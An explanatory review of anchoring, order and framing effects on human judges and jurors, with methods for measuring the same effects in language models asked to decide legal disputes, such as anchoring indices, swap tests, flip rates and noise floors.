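# Framing, anchoring and order effects when language models decide disputes

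## What it means for a decision-maker to be swayed

Anchoring, order and framing effects are changes in a judgment caused by how a question is presented rather than by its substance. Psychologists have studied them for decades, in ordinary people as well as in judges and jurors. They now also matter for language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots, because these models are candidates for work that judges, arbitrators and complaint handlers do. An *adjudicator model* is a language model asked to decide a dispute or draft the decision.

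In an invented dispute, a builder has extended a householder's kitchen. The householder paid the contract price in full, but the two agreed to extra work (a moved wall, new drains) informally, without setting a price. The builder sues for the unpaid value of the extras. The householder answers that some of the work is defective and the rest is worth little. The file contains photographs, receipts for materials and an engineer's report. The law entitles the builder to a reasonable price for sound work.

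A dispute can be presented differently while the evidence and the law stay the same. The builder could demand 20,000 or 60,000. The judge could read the builder's statement before or after the householder's. The petition could ask the court to make the householder pay for work received, or to stop the householder from keeping work without paying for it, though both requests seek the same order for the same sum. Any of these changes might affect the size of the award, or even who wins.

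### Anchors, order and frames

The builder's demand is an *anchor*, which is a number, score or earlier decision that the decider sees before judging. An *anchoring effect* is a shift of the judgment towards the anchor beyond what the anchor's relevance justifies. In a well-known 1974 experiment, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated the percentage of United Nations member countries that were African. The wheel's number was obviously irrelevant, but the median guess was 25 among people who saw 10 and 45 among those who saw 65.

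Legal decision-makers hear many numbers, some with little bearing on the case. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (2021), by Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, lists anchors that experimenters have tested on them: the plaintiff's demand, a statutory cap on damages, an expert witness's figure, a sum in inadmissible evidence, an award on a television court show, and even a value in a meritless objection by the defendant. Movement towards an anchor is called *assimilation*, and movement away from it is called *contrast*. Some researchers believe contrast happens when a plaintiff asks for an absurd amount and loses credibility. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites studies that found similar effects in models doing numerical estimation, negotiation and decision tasks.

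An *order effect* is a change in judgment when the same material is presented in a different order. If the first material weighs more, the effect is *primacy*; if the last weighs more, it is *recency*. Neither is a fixed human trait. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports that recency occurred when pieces of evidence conflicted, was stronger when they were further apart, and was still significant after training meant to help people with the task. Lawsuits consist largely of conflicting evidence. A procedure can also include an *intermediate judgment*, a provisional assessment that the decider makes after seeing part of the evidence. For example, an arbitrator might write down a tentative figure after reading only the builder's statement, and that figure may then act as an anchor.

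A *framing effect* is a change in judgment when the same facts and the same request are worded differently. It violates invariance, the principle that different descriptions of the same choice should lead to the same preference. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), Tversky and Kahneman say invariance is so basic that theories of choice usually assume it without stating it, and then show that people violate it. Respondents read statistics on two treatments for lung cancer, surgery and radiation. One group of 217 saw the number of patients who survived (90 of 100 live through surgery and recovery), and another group of 336 saw the same statistics as deaths (10 of 100 die). Only 18% of the first group preferred radiation, compared with 44% of the second. Experienced physicians were no less affected than clinic patients. Their earlier paper, *The framing of decisions and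 the psychology of choice* (1981), had found preference reversals with both real money and hypothetical sums.

*Framing* quotes a 1981 definition of a "decision frame" as the decider's conception of the acts, outcomes and contingencies that belong to a choice. Under this definition, the decider's own norms and habits shape the frame along with the problem's wording. So one judge might see a difference between the builder's two petitions where another sees none.

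### Proper and improper influence

Some shifts are reasonable, and those caused by a demand are hard to judge because a demand can be evidence. The builder knows what the drains cost. A builder who asks for 60,000 may have done more work, or harder work, than one who asks for 20,000, so a judge with thin evidence on price has some reason to consider the figure. Bystranowski and colleagues make a similar point about damages claims generally, where the amount may indicate how badly the plaintiff suffered. But they also cite a 1996 experiment in which a higher demand raised the award without changing how severe people thought the harm was. If the demand had worked as information about harm, the perceived harm should have risen too. A similar check would be useful in the builder's case. The decider can be asked how much sound work the builder did, as well as what it is worth, to see whether a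 higher demand changes the first answer.

A demand can also bind the court. Under Article 58 in droit-bilingue.ch's *Swiss Civil Procedure Code* (2008), a court may not award a party more than it requested, or less than the opponent has acknowledged, unless a statute frees the court from the parties' requests. Similarly, under lexmea's *§ 308 ZPO*, from the German code, a court has no power to grant what a party has not requested, including interest. If the builder asked for 20,000, a Swiss or German judge who thinks the extras are worth 24,000 must still stop at 20,000, so the award matches the demand because the law requires it.

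Argument is a third kind of influence, and a court has to be open to it to do its job. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, start from the right to be heard, which is worth little if no argument could change the judge's mind. But a judge who sides with whichever advocate writes better is no longer deciding the case on its merits. Suttle and Lillis decline to say how persuadable a judge should be, and it is hard to see how anyone could, at least for the disputes they study, on which appellate judges had split.

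A workable test is that an influence is proper when the thing that changed gives the decider a reason, in evidence or in law, to decide differently. A receipt that turns up late, a legal ceiling and a good point about the engineer's report all give such a reason. A number from a wheel of fortune does not, and neither does reversing the order of two complete statements, provided the reversal changes nothing else. If the householder's statement begins "as the builder admits above", moving it to the top leaves "above" referring to nothing. Reversal may also shift the burden of proof if the judge loses track of who is claiming from whom. Rewording needs similar care, because a request for payment and a request for a declaration that payment is due can have different legal consequences.

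Changing the order or wording of a case file can test a decision-maker even when nobody knows the right verdict. If the builder wins with one order and loses with the other, and the two files are otherwise equivalent, the verdict has depended on something that should not count. Consistent verdicts are not necessarily good ones, though. A decision-maker that awarded 15,000 in every building dispute would be unaffected by anchors, but its verdicts would be useless because they ignored the facts of each case.

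### How a language model comes to decide a case

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, unless an operator has set it to always take the most probable one. An early random difference can change the rest of the text, so two runs on the same case file may end with different winners.

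The model receives everything about a case in one input, the prompt. Suttle and Lillis used a short, typical prompt. It starts with an instruction to analyse how a court of the relevant country should decide, followed by the facts, the central legal issue and the two sides' arguments, one after the other. It also includes instructions to think step by step about which party should prevail and to put only that party's name on the last line. For the builder's case, the operator would paste in the file and the two statements. Someone has to choose which statement goes first or randomise the order, as Suttle and Lillis did in their main experiment.

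Many current models can also generate reasoning before the answer, and operators can limit its length. Suttle and Lillis ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the September 29, 2025 version) once with a reasoning budget of 8,192 tokens and once with 1,024. They sensibly counted these as separate set-ups, since the same model may decide differently with a different budget.

The last step is extraction, in which a program or a person turns the text into a verdict or a sum. This step can go wrong. In the main experiment, Suttle and Lillis discarded 35 trials, 0.15% of the total, because no party's name was clear at the end. Occasionally the name on the last line contradicted the reasoning above it, and they still counted the last line. Sums of money are no easier to extract, because an answer may mention the demand, a deduction for defects, and interest before the award.

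*LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gives a general description of how models are used to grade other models' writing. It treats an evaluation as a function that takes the criteria, the item under judgment and any reference material, and returns a result, an explanation and sometimes feedback. It separates scoring a single item from comparing two, and warns that the methods can disagree, so that an answer with a score of 5 may lose a direct comparison to an answer with a score of 4. A court's questions can be divided in a similar way. "How much is the work worth?" requires a number, while "who should prevail?" requires a choice between two parties. A model may be steady on one kind of question and unsteady on the other, so a test of one is weak evidence about the other. Li and colleagues add that results often depend on the prompt template, even when no one has tried to bias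 the model.

Models have a large advantage over people in these experiments because they can decide each version of a dispute without being influenced by the other. A human judge who has just valued the extras after a demand of 20,000 cannot value them afresh after a demand of 60,000, so experiments on people usually give each version to a different group. A model that starts a new conversation, with any memory feature switched off, keeps nothing from the last one, so the same model can decide both versions a hundred times each.

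### Measuring a shift in money

The *anchoring index* is the difference between the mean judgments under a high and a low anchor, divided by the difference between the anchors. Suppose that demands of 20,000 and 60,000 yield mean awards of 14,000 and 24,000. Then

(24,000 − 14,000) / (60,000 − 20,000) = 10,000 / 40,000 = 0.25.

Each extra 1,000 in the demand has brought the builder 250 on average. An index of 0 means that the demand had no effect on awards, and an index of 1 means that awards rose by as much as the demand did. A negative index means that awards fell as the demand rose, which is called contrast. The medians from the wheel-of-fortune experiment give an index of 20/55, or about 0.36.

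The method goes back to Jacowitz and Kahneman's *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (1995). They first asked a separate group to estimate each quantity without an anchor, then used the 15th and 85th percentiles of that group's answers as anchors. The index depends heavily on the choice of anchors. If the builder demanded 600,000 and the mean award rose to 60,000, the index against the 20,000 demand would be 46,000/580,000, or 0.08. Anchoring would look weaker than before on the index, even though the householder would pay 36,000 more.

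In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) put typical human results at 0.4 to 0.6. They asked models 60 questions on general knowledge and everyday decisions, usually with 100 runs for each anchor. GPT-4o scored 0.34, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.28 and the tiny Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored 0.62. All three models date from 2024 or January 2025, so the figures indicate the rough scale of the effect but little about how a model on sale in December 2026 would behave. Huang and colleagues used medians instead of means, which reduces the influence of a few extreme answers. They also dropped the minus sign from negative results, so a model that moved away from an anchor scored the same as one that moved towards it. As a result, random differences between the two groups of answers could only push the average up.

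The index by itself does not separate proper from improper influence. Suppose that deciders who see no demand would value the builder's extras at 12,000, 24,000 or 36,000, in equal numbers. Their average is 24,000, the same as under the high demand, so the whole gap comes from the low demand. Under the Swiss or German ceiling, a demand of 20,000 forces the two higher valuations down to 20,000, and the average falls to about 17,300 without any anchoring. The law therefore accounts for roughly 6,700 of the 10,000 gap. Only the other 3,300 could be anchoring, which gives an index of about 0.08. To separate the two effects more cleanly, an experimenter can use two demands that both lie above any plausible value of the work, or ask for a valuation before anyone applies the ceiling.

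### Measuring a change of winner

When a model picks a winner rather than awarding a sum of money, the usual test for order effects is the *swap test*, which runs the same case twice, the second time with the order of the parties and their arguments reversed. The *flip rate* is the share of swap tests in which a different party wins after the reversal. *Position bias* is narrower. It is a consistent preference for whichever party appears first, or second, in the prompt. A model can have a high flip rate without position bias if the reversal helps the party originally listed first in some cases and the party originally listed second in others.

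A flip rate of 18% may be due entirely to chance, because a model that samples its output at random will sometimes give different answers to identical prompts. The rate at which two such answers disagree is the model's *noise floor*. Suppose a model gives its usual answer to the builder's case with probability c. In two independent runs, the chance that the first gives the usual answer and the second does not is c(1 − c). The reverse is equally likely, so the noise floor is 2c(1 − c). That is 9.5% for c = 0.95, 18% for c = 0.9 and 32% for c = 0.8. Suttle and Lillis, who reversed the parties in tests of 20 model set-ups, report a measure of each set-up's consistency next to its flip rate.

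With many cases, the floor has to be computed for each case and then averaged. If a model is certain in half its cases (c = 1) and less certain in the other half (c = 0.8), its average c is 0.9, and applying the formula to that average gives 18%. The true floor is 16%, the average of 0% and 32%.

Even a proper comparison of swapped and repeated prompts can make a large order effect look small. Suppose the builder wins 90% of runs when the builder's statement comes first and 60% when it comes second. A swap test then flips the decision with probability 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6, which is 42%. Repeating the identical prompt gives disagreement in 18% of pairs in the first order and 48% in the second, an average of 33%. The flip rate exceeds this noise by only 9 percentage points, although going second lowers the builder's chance of winning by 30 points. In general, the excess equals the square of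 the difference in win rates, here 0.3 × 0.3. The 30-point difference is what matters to a party in a real dispute, and measuring it takes many runs in each order, with a separate win rate for each.

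## Experiments on human judges: the pull of numbers

The builder's demand of 60,000 for the kitchen extras may give the judge some information about the work. Experimenters have therefore tested whether less informative numbers still influence awards and criminal sentences in invented cases.

Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie (2015), in *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*, describe an experiment from their earlier study of 167 US federal magistrate judges. The judges read about a plaintiff badly injured by the defendant's delivery truck. The defendant admitted liability, so the judges only had to set the damages. Half of them did so straight away. The other half first ruled on a motion to dismiss the case on the ground that it was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for such a dispute to reach a federal court. The motion was frivolous, and almost all of them denied it. Even so,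 the judges who ruled on the motion awarded $882,000 on average, 29% less than the $1,249,000 awarded by those who had not seen it.

Bystranowski and colleagues include this comparison in their meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier experiments. They count 116 judges in the comparison and report an effect size, *Cohen's d*, of 0.42. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' average judgments, divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread) of judgments within the groups. Unlike the anchoring index, it doesn't require two anchors, so it can be used when one group saw no number. If awards followed a bell curve, a d of 0.42 would mean that a random judge from the group without the motion had a 62% chance of awarding more than a random judge from the group with it. The confidence interval only just excludes zero, so the real effect could be much smaller.

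The same researchers then tested whether judges were influenced by numbers they are legally required to ignore. In one experiment, judges valued the same plaintiff's injuries after presiding over an imaginary settlement conference. Some learned that the plaintiff would have settled for $175,000, and others that the plaintiff would accept no less than $10 million. The low figure lowered awards and the high figure raised them, although the materials repeated the rule against using anything disclosed in settlement talks. In another experiment, bankruptcy judges set a new interest rate on a trucker's loan. Those who knew the original rate was 21% chose a higher rate than those who did not, even after a reminder that the Supreme Court considered the original rate irrelevant. This effect was fairly weak (d = 0.37), and its confidence interval includes zero.

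An irrelevant number had a much larger effect on awards when administrative law judges had to set compensation for the mental anguish of a worker whom a supervisor had racially abused and then fired. The worker mentioned having seen a similar plaintiff win damages on a court television show. Some judges also read the amount, $415,300. Their median award was $50,000, compared with $6,250 among judges who read the same testimony without the figure.

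### A journalist, a random demand and a pair of dice

In Germany, Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack tested numbers even less connected to the case and reported the results in *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006). Englich's *Blind or Biased?* (2006) gives further details of the procedure.

In the first experiment, the number came from an irrelevant source. Legal professionals read the file of a rape case and then imagined a journalist asking whether the sentence would be higher or lower than a given figure, which was one year for some and three years for others. The higher figure led to longer sentences.

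The researchers next tested a random demand on practising judges and prosecutors, who had 13 years of experience on average and were recruited at an educational conference. Participants read about a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. The prosecutor in the case demanded either three or nine months on probation, and the researchers told participants that this number was random and reflected no legal expertise. Participants said whether the demand was too low, too high or just right, and then chose a sentence. Again, the higher demand led to higher sentences.

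Some participants might not have believed that the demand was random, so in the third experiment participants produced it themselves. Junior lawyers with some courtroom experience threw dice and wrote the result on their questionnaires as the prosecutor's demand. The researchers had loaded the dice so that they always gave three or nine. Most of the lawyers (79%) said the demand was not relevant to their decision, but those who had thrown nine still gave higher sentences than those who had thrown three.

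In both shoplifting experiments, the demands and sentences were in months on probation, and no sentence exceeded twelve months. Rachlinski and colleagues describe the dice throwers as judges and the crime as robbery, but in Englich's own account they were junior lawyers and the crime was shoplifting. Whether the dice throwers were judges affects how much the experiments prove, because the experienced judges and prosecutors had only the researchers' word that the demand was random, and those who saw the dice for themselves were beginners.

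The meta-analysis by Bystranowski and colleagues gives d values of 0.83 for the journalist's question (42 participants), 0.71 for the announced random demand (39) and 0.80 for the dice (52). *Playing dice with criminal sentences* reports that expertise and experience did not reduce the effect. Englich adds that experienced judges were as biased as junior lawyers but felt much more certain of their decisions. This is plausible, but the evidence from experienced judges is limited. In one experiment Englich cites, a first-year computer science student played the prosecutor and still influenced experienced trial judges. Only 16 judges took part, and the meta-analysis gives a confidence interval for the effect that includes zero.

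### The size of the effect across experiments

Bystranowski and colleagues pooled 93 effects from 29 studies published between 1989 and 2018. The studies had 8,549 participants, of whom 2,177 were legal professionals or law students. The average d was 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.73) in experiments that compared an anchor with no anchor, and 0.91 (0.69 to 1.12) in those that compared a high anchor with a low one. The second figure should be larger because high and low anchors move judgments in opposite directions. If judgments follow a bell curve, a d of 0.91 means that someone who saw the high anchor would give a higher judgment than someone who saw the low one about 74% of the time, compared with 50% if anchors had no effect.

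These averages may be too high, because Bystranowski and colleagues found some signs of publication bias, which arises when studies with weak results stay unpublished. The results also vary more than chance would explain. For example, experiments with international arbitrators gave d values of 0.03, 0.36 and 1.75 for high against low anchors. An average of 0.91 therefore poorly predicts the effect in any particular kind of case.

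Some of the variation might come from who decides. Legal training could help people disregard irrelevant facts, and knowledge of past cases gives professionals better numbers to start from. Bystranowski and colleagues expected weaker anchoring among professionals for these reasons, but they describe the evidence that expertise matters as preliminary. Few experiments have given lawyers and laypeople the same case, so a difference between the two groups in the pooled data could be due to differences in the cases. Bystranowski and colleagues also counted law students as professionals, because there were too few studies of students to analyze separately.

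The evidence on relevance is preliminary too, and the categories are hard to interpret. Bystranowski and colleagues classified an anchor as irrelevant if it was uninformative or if the law excluded it. This category therefore covers both a number shouted by a heckler in court and a sum named by a plaintiff in settlement talks, though the plaintiff's sum may reveal a lot about the injury even when the judge must not use it. They classified party demands as potentially relevant, and anchors such as awards in similar cases, reliable expert opinions and legal caps on damages as relevant.

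Civil and criminal cases are just as hard to compare. Bystranowski and colleagues expected weaker anchoring in criminal cases because statutes usually limit the possible sentences, while a damages award can be almost any sum. Their tables contain twelve comparisons of high and low anchors from sentencing experiments by Englich and various co-authors. The simple average is about 0.92, almost the same as the figure for all cases. But Englich's participants were legally trained, while most in the meta-analysis were laypeople, so the similar averages do not rule out a difference between the two areas of law.

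Legislators introduce caps on damages to hold awards down, but a cap also gives judges a large number they might otherwise never have considered. Rachlinski and colleagues found that judges who knew of a cap awarded more than judges who did not. In the meta-analysis, the effect is 0.95 for their American judges and 0.46 for their Canadian ones. Bystranowski and colleagues, quoted by Palo Alto University, concluded that caps may raise damages instead of lowering them. They also concluded that anchoring seems weaker when a case contains several salient numbers, and suggested giving decision-makers a meaningful number, such as the average award in that type of case.

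### How an anchor could change a sentence

Englich, Mussweiler and Strack explain their results by *selective accessibility*, the idea that considering a number makes the facts that fit it easier to recall. Suppose a judge in the shoplifting case has to say whether nine months is too high. The judge first assumes that nine months might be right and looks for facts that would justify it, such as that this is the woman's twelfth theft and that she may well steal again. Even if the judge then rejects nine months as too harsh, these facts are fresh in the judge's mind and weigh more heavily in the final sentence. A judge who considers three months is more likely to think of mitigating facts, such as how little she took, and so gives a lower sentence.

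On this account, a number can influence a judge who does not trust it, which is why dice can have an effect. The three researchers tested the idea in a fourth experiment and found that incriminating arguments were more accessible to participants who had seen a high demand than to those who had seen a low one.

The account also predicts a stronger effect when the judge has to evaluate the number explicitly. Imhoff and Nickolaus (2021), in *Combined Anchoring*, cite a study in which a spectator shouted either "Give him five years in jail!" or "Set him free!" The effect could disappear when participants did not have to say whether the heckler's suggestion was too high or too low. The magistrate judges who ruled on the $75,000 motion had to make this kind of comparison. The judges who read about the television award did not, but the number still influenced them, so an explicit comparison may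 strengthen anchoring but is not necessary for it.

According to a rival account, *scale distortion*, an anchor changes how people use a scale but not their view of the facts. Rachlinski and colleagues describe the main evidence, from experiments by Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon. People who had just estimated a raccoon's weight gave lower estimates of a giraffe's weight in pounds, but their estimates of its height and of how many grand pianos would balance it did not change. They seem to have imagined the same giraffe but attached a smaller number to it. Similarly, an anchor could change how many months a judge gives for a theft without changing the judge's opinion of the theft. This would fit the 1996 damages experiment, in which a higher demand raised the award but not the perceived harm. It would also fit a finding by Rachlinski and colleagues that judges imposed shorter sentences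 when they sentenced in months instead of years.

Bystranowski and colleagues think the evidence does not favour either account, and that each may explain part of anchoring. The two accounts suggest different remedies. Looking for arguments against the number should help a judge who has been thinking mostly of incriminating facts. It would do less for a judge who sees the facts correctly but has a poor sense of how many months judges usually give for them. That judge would benefit more from a list of sentences in comparable cases.

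### Two demands in the same case

Most experiments present a single anchor, but judges usually hear from both sides. In a German criminal trial the prosecution proposes a sentence first and the defence then proposes its own. Englich argued that this order harms defendants because judges give the prosecutor's demand disproportionate weight and defence lawyers move their recommendations towards it without noticing. Englich therefore suggested that defendants might do better if the defence spoke first.

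Imhoff and Nickolaus tested whether the first demand has more influence on the person passing sentence. They preregistered the experiment, recording their predictions and analysis plan in advance. They recruited 475 law students from advanced criminal law lectures at several universities. The students read a file on a man who had seen his partner kissing another man in a bar and killed the other man with a blow from a glass bottle. The file included police and medical reports, witness statements, the relevant law and closing speeches from both sides. The students then had to choose a prison sentence, but nobody asked them to evaluate the demands.

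Imhoff and Nickolaus used three pairs of demands and presented each pair in both orders, with about 80 students in each of the six groups. These were the results, in months:

| Prosecution's demand | Defence's demand | Mean sentence, prosecution first | Mean sentence, defence first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 75 | 89.5 | 87.9 |
| 153 | 75 | 102.9 | 102.6 |
| 153 | 27 | 84.7 | 85.8 |

When the prosecution asked for 48 months more, sentences rose by about 14 months, an anchoring index of 0.29. When the defence asked for 48 months less, sentences fell by about 17.5 months, an index of 0.37. The defence could therefore offset a tougher prosecution demand by lowering its own.

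The order of the demands made almost no difference, with sentences averaging 0.2 months longer across the three pairs when the prosecution spoke first. The means and standard deviations that Imhoff and Nickolaus report give a 95% confidence interval from about 4 months shorter to 5 months longer. Speaking first could therefore still give a modest advantage, but the effect would be much smaller than that of changing either demand by 48 months. The students could turn back to the first demand before deciding, which may have weakened any order effect. Imhoff and Nickolaus reply that real judges also have both demands in their notes. Their result covers only the order of the demands, not the order of evidence.

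This experiment doesn't refute Englich's argument about defence lawyers, because Imhoff and Nickolaus fixed the defence's demand in advance, so the prosecution could not influence it. They doubt that experienced lawyers would let the prosecution's demand raise their own, but Englich reports that defence lawyers do. At an index of 0.37, a defence lawyer who raises their demand by ten months after hearing the prosecution adds nearly four months to the client's expected sentence.

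Individual sentences also varied much more when the demands were far apart. Demands of 105 and 75 months have the same average as demands of 153 and 27, and they led to similar average sentences, but the standard deviations were about 30 months for the distant demands and 14 to 21 for the closer ones. Imhoff and Nickolaus conclude that some students followed the prosecution, others followed the defence, and few took the midpoint. Extreme demands on both sides can therefore make a defendant's sentence depend more on which judge hears the case.

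### When following a demand is reasonable

Imhoff and Nickolaus acknowledge that their students may have acted sensibly. A prosecutor and a defence lawyer are legal experts who know the case, so an inexperienced judge could reasonably treat their proposals as advice. A sentence between the two proposals might also be easier for both sides to accept. Rachlinski and colleagues raise a similar objection to most of their own experiments. The defendant's motion might signal that the injury was minor, and a 21% interest rate might signal that the borrower was a bad risk.

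A dice roll carries no information about a theft. If people followed demands only for the information in them, the lawyers who threw nine should have given the same sentences as those who threw three. Their sentences differed, so at least some anchoring happens without any information in the number. The experiment in which experienced judges and prosecutors were told that the demand was random supports the same conclusion, as long as they believed it.

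This conclusion is still open to some objections. Rachlinski and colleagues think the dice may have seemed so strange that participants did not take the task seriously. About a fifth of the lawyers did not describe the demand set by the dice as irrelevant. Before choosing a sentence, participants also had to say whether the demand was too high or too low, which real judges do not normally have to do. Imhoff and Nickolaus note that a wish to stay consistent with that first answer could produce an anchoring effect by itself. For example, a judge who had just called nine months too low would contradict that answer by imposing six.

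The dice result, even if accepted completely, does not show how much of the response to a real demand is improper. One way to find out is to give similar people the same numbers from relevant and irrelevant sources, as Glöckner and Englich did in 2015. Imhoff and Nickolaus say that the irrelevant anchors in that work had no effect, but Bystranowski and colleagues list a d of 0.74 for irrelevant anchors and 1.49 for relevant ones. If the listed figures are right, about half the effect remained when the source gave no reason to follow the number. The other half could be a proper use of information or too much attention to an official demand. Each figure comes from only 44 participants, and the confidence intervals overlap.

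### From invented cases to real awards

Almost all of this evidence comes from *vignettes*, short written descriptions of invented cases. Bystranowski and colleagues note that a number may stand out more in a short text than in a real trial, which could exaggerate anchoring. Imhoff and Nickolaus add that people probably think less carefully when no real person will go to prison. A judge in a real case may also spend days hearing evidence, see several competing figures and have to write reasons that another court can review. Rachlinski and colleagues cite evidence that having to explain a decision reduces anchoring, but asking judges for an explanation did not reduce it in their own television-show experiment.

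Court records contain real decisions, but lawyers ask for more when injuries are worse, so demands and awards would be linked even if judges ignored the demands. Rachlinski and colleagues cite a study that partly avoids this problem. Clerical mistakes on sentencing forms in Maryland had produced wrong recommendations, and judges' sentences followed the mistakes. The mistakes were unrelated to the seriousness of the crimes, so this is good evidence that anchoring also happens in real courts. Rachlinski and colleagues also cite a more reassuring study of juries. The researchers watched recordings of real deliberations and concluded that warnings about lawyers' demands were overstated, because the jurors were less receptive to plaintiffs' figures than participants in mock trials usually are.

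None of these studies estimates what share of real awards anchors have changed, or by how much. Rachlinski and Wistrich (2017), in *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers*, reviewed research on judges more broadly and found no usable estimate of the number of cases that politics, prejudice or other misjudgments distort. They also warn that researchers tend to look for judges' failings, which probably makes judges seem worse than they are.

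## Experiments on human judges: order and wording

In the German homicide experiment, the order of the two demands made almost no difference. Studies that changed the order of the evidence have more often found a recency effect, in which later evidence has more influence.

### The order of the evidence

*Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making* (Wojciechowski, White and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in Poland with 40 criminal court judges, 18 prosecutors, 22 attorneys and 40 people without legal training. The participants read summaries of six real criminal cases. Each summary had one part suggesting guilt and another suggesting innocence, and the researchers varied which came first. In three of the cases, participants rated the suspect's guilt from 1 to 10 only after reading both parts. In the other three, they also gave a rating after the first part.

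Suspects seemed guiltier when the incriminating part came last. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average gap between the two orders was 0.21 for laypeople, 0.14 for judges (a little more than one point on the original scale), 0.12 for prosecutors and 0.08 for attorneys. The differences between the professions were not statistically significant (p = 0.073), and Wojciechowski and colleagues conclude that they have no evidence of a weaker effect in any group. The effect may still have varied between groups, because the judges' gap was a third smaller than the laypeople's, and with so few prosecutors and attorneys a real difference could easily go undetected.

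The gap also varied between cases and was largest (0.29) in a drug case. In one part, police found powder on a man, a quick test indicated amphetamine, and he admitted buying it. In the other, a laboratory found that the powder was a different mixture, which was not on the list of banned substances. There was no gap in a case about a stolen phone, where the two parts hardly contradicted each other.

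Reversing the parts may sometimes have changed how readers understood the events. In another drug case, a boy names the suspect as his dealer in one part and, when "questioned again", takes it back in the other. Someone who reads the retraction first might think that the boy later returned to his accusation. The gap in that case was only 0.11, so this problem cannot explain the whole result.

Making an intermediate judgment strengthened the recency effect. Among participants who read the incriminating part first, those who had rated it gave lower final ratings of guilt than those who had only read it. This is a contrast effect, in which the final rating moves further away from the first. Anchoring would have kept the final rating higher.

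Wojciechowski and colleagues explain this with quantum probability, which uses mathematics from physics without any claim about the physics of the brain. An arrow of length one represents the reader's opinion, and two lines at right angles represent guilt and innocence. Evidence rotates the arrow, and answering a question makes it jump to the line for that answer. The probability of answering "innocent" is the square of the arrow's length along the innocence line.

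Suppose the incriminating part leaves the arrow 10 degrees past the guilt line, on the side away from innocence, and the exonerating part then turns it 60 degrees towards innocence. The arrow ends 50 degrees from the guilt line, so the probability of "innocent" is sin² 50°, or 59%. If the reader answers "guilty" before seeing the second part, the arrow jumps to the guilt line and then ends 60 degrees from it, which raises the probability to 75%. But the result depends on where the arrow starts. If it had stopped 10 degrees short of the guilt line, the same intermediate answer would have lowered the probability from 88% to 75%. A more ordinary possibility is that people who have written down a number feel that new evidence calls for a visible change.

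As preliminary support for the quantum account, the researchers report that cases with a larger order effect also showed a larger effect of the intermediate rating (a correlation of 0.84). But they had only six cases, and the two measures overlap. They measured the intermediate rating's effect as half the difference between the order effects with and without that rating, then correlated it with the order effect when the rating was included. If the two order effects were unrelated and equally variable, this overlap alone would produce a correlation of about 0.7.

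The participants did the task in their own time, so nobody could check that they read the two parts in the intended order. But 52 psychology students who did it under supervision showed both effects. Three weeks later, the students who returned judged the same cases with the names changed. The order effect remained, but the effect of the intermediate judgment had disappeared. Many students said they remembered the cases.

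### Stating a leaning halfway

In *Defendant Should Have the Last Word*, Engel, Glöckner and Timme (2017) tested whether speaking last helps at trial. They started from the fact that the defendant has the last word in a German criminal trial, while in a US federal trial the prosecution may answer the defence's closing argument. They ran two online experiments from Bonn with 221 and 332 participants, who acted as jurors in the case of an employee accused of stealing from a company safe. Participants saw each piece of evidence once and could not go back to it.

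The second experiment compared three orders: incriminating evidence first, exonerating evidence first, and a mixed order. Participants convicted about 25 percentage points more often when the incriminating evidence came last than when it came first, and the mixed order fell in between. In the first experiment, which had no exonerating-first order, participants who saw the incriminating evidence first thought guilt less likely than those who saw the mixed order, but the difference in convictions was not statistically significant.

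Halfway through each experiment, about half the participants had to say which verdict they were leaning towards. This had no significant effect on recency. In the second experiment, according to the researchers' statistical model, 60% of those who had seen only incriminating evidence at that point leaned towards conviction, compared with 12% of those who had seen mainly exonerating evidence. By the end, the conviction rate was 33% in the first group and 58% in the second.

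Engel and colleagues infer that people correct for a provisional verdict based on incomplete evidence, and they call this comforting news for criminal policy. But both groups had seen the same evidence by the end, so an accurate correction would have produced equal conviction rates, whereas the actual rates differed by 25 points in the opposite direction.

These results conflict less with the Polish ones than they seem to. In the second Bonn experiment, stating a leaning reduced the effect of order on the estimated probability of guilt by about 4 percentage points. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from an 18-point reduction to a 10-point increase, so an intermediate judgment could still have strengthened recency somewhat. The tasks also differed, with the Polish participants giving a numerical rating and the Bonn participants only choosing between guilty and not guilty.

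### Why earlier findings disagree

Older experiments on order effects have conflicting results. Engel and colleagues cite a 1969 experiment in which jurors favoured the side they read first, a 1972 experiment that found a recency effect in three of its four conditions, and a 1990 experiment in which the direction of the effect depended on how much participants enjoyed thinking. One likely reason for the conflict is that the experiments asked people to answer in different ways.

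Qiao and Lagnado (2025), in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, gave 159 people recruited online a case loosely based on that of Sally Clark, an English mother wrongly convicted of killing her two baby sons. The case had four pieces of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence. One group estimated the probability of guilt after each piece, and the other only after each set of four.

The people who judged step by step showed a clear recency effect. Their average final estimate was 67% when the prosecution's evidence came last and 48% when the defence's came last, and their verdicts also depended on the order. The people who judged a whole set at a time showed no significant order effect, even though they too made an intermediate judgment between the two sets.

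In a second experiment, 93 people judged the first set of evidence piece by piece and the second set as a whole. The final estimates were 61% with the prosecution last and 55% with the defence last, a difference that was not statistically significant. Qiao and Lagnado conclude that recency arises when people judge the most recent evidence piece by piece. The second experiment supports this only weakly, because the confidence interval for the difference extends to a recency effect of about 15 points.

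Step-by-step judging can produce recency. Suppose a juror starts with a 50% estimate of guilt and, after each piece of evidence, moves halfway toward certainty of guilt or innocence. An incriminating piece raises the estimate to 75%, and an exonerating piece then lowers it to 37.5%. In the opposite order, the estimate falls to 25% and then rises to 62.5%. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, avoids this problem. If one piece of evidence triples the odds of guilt and another cuts them to a third, the odds end where they started in either order.

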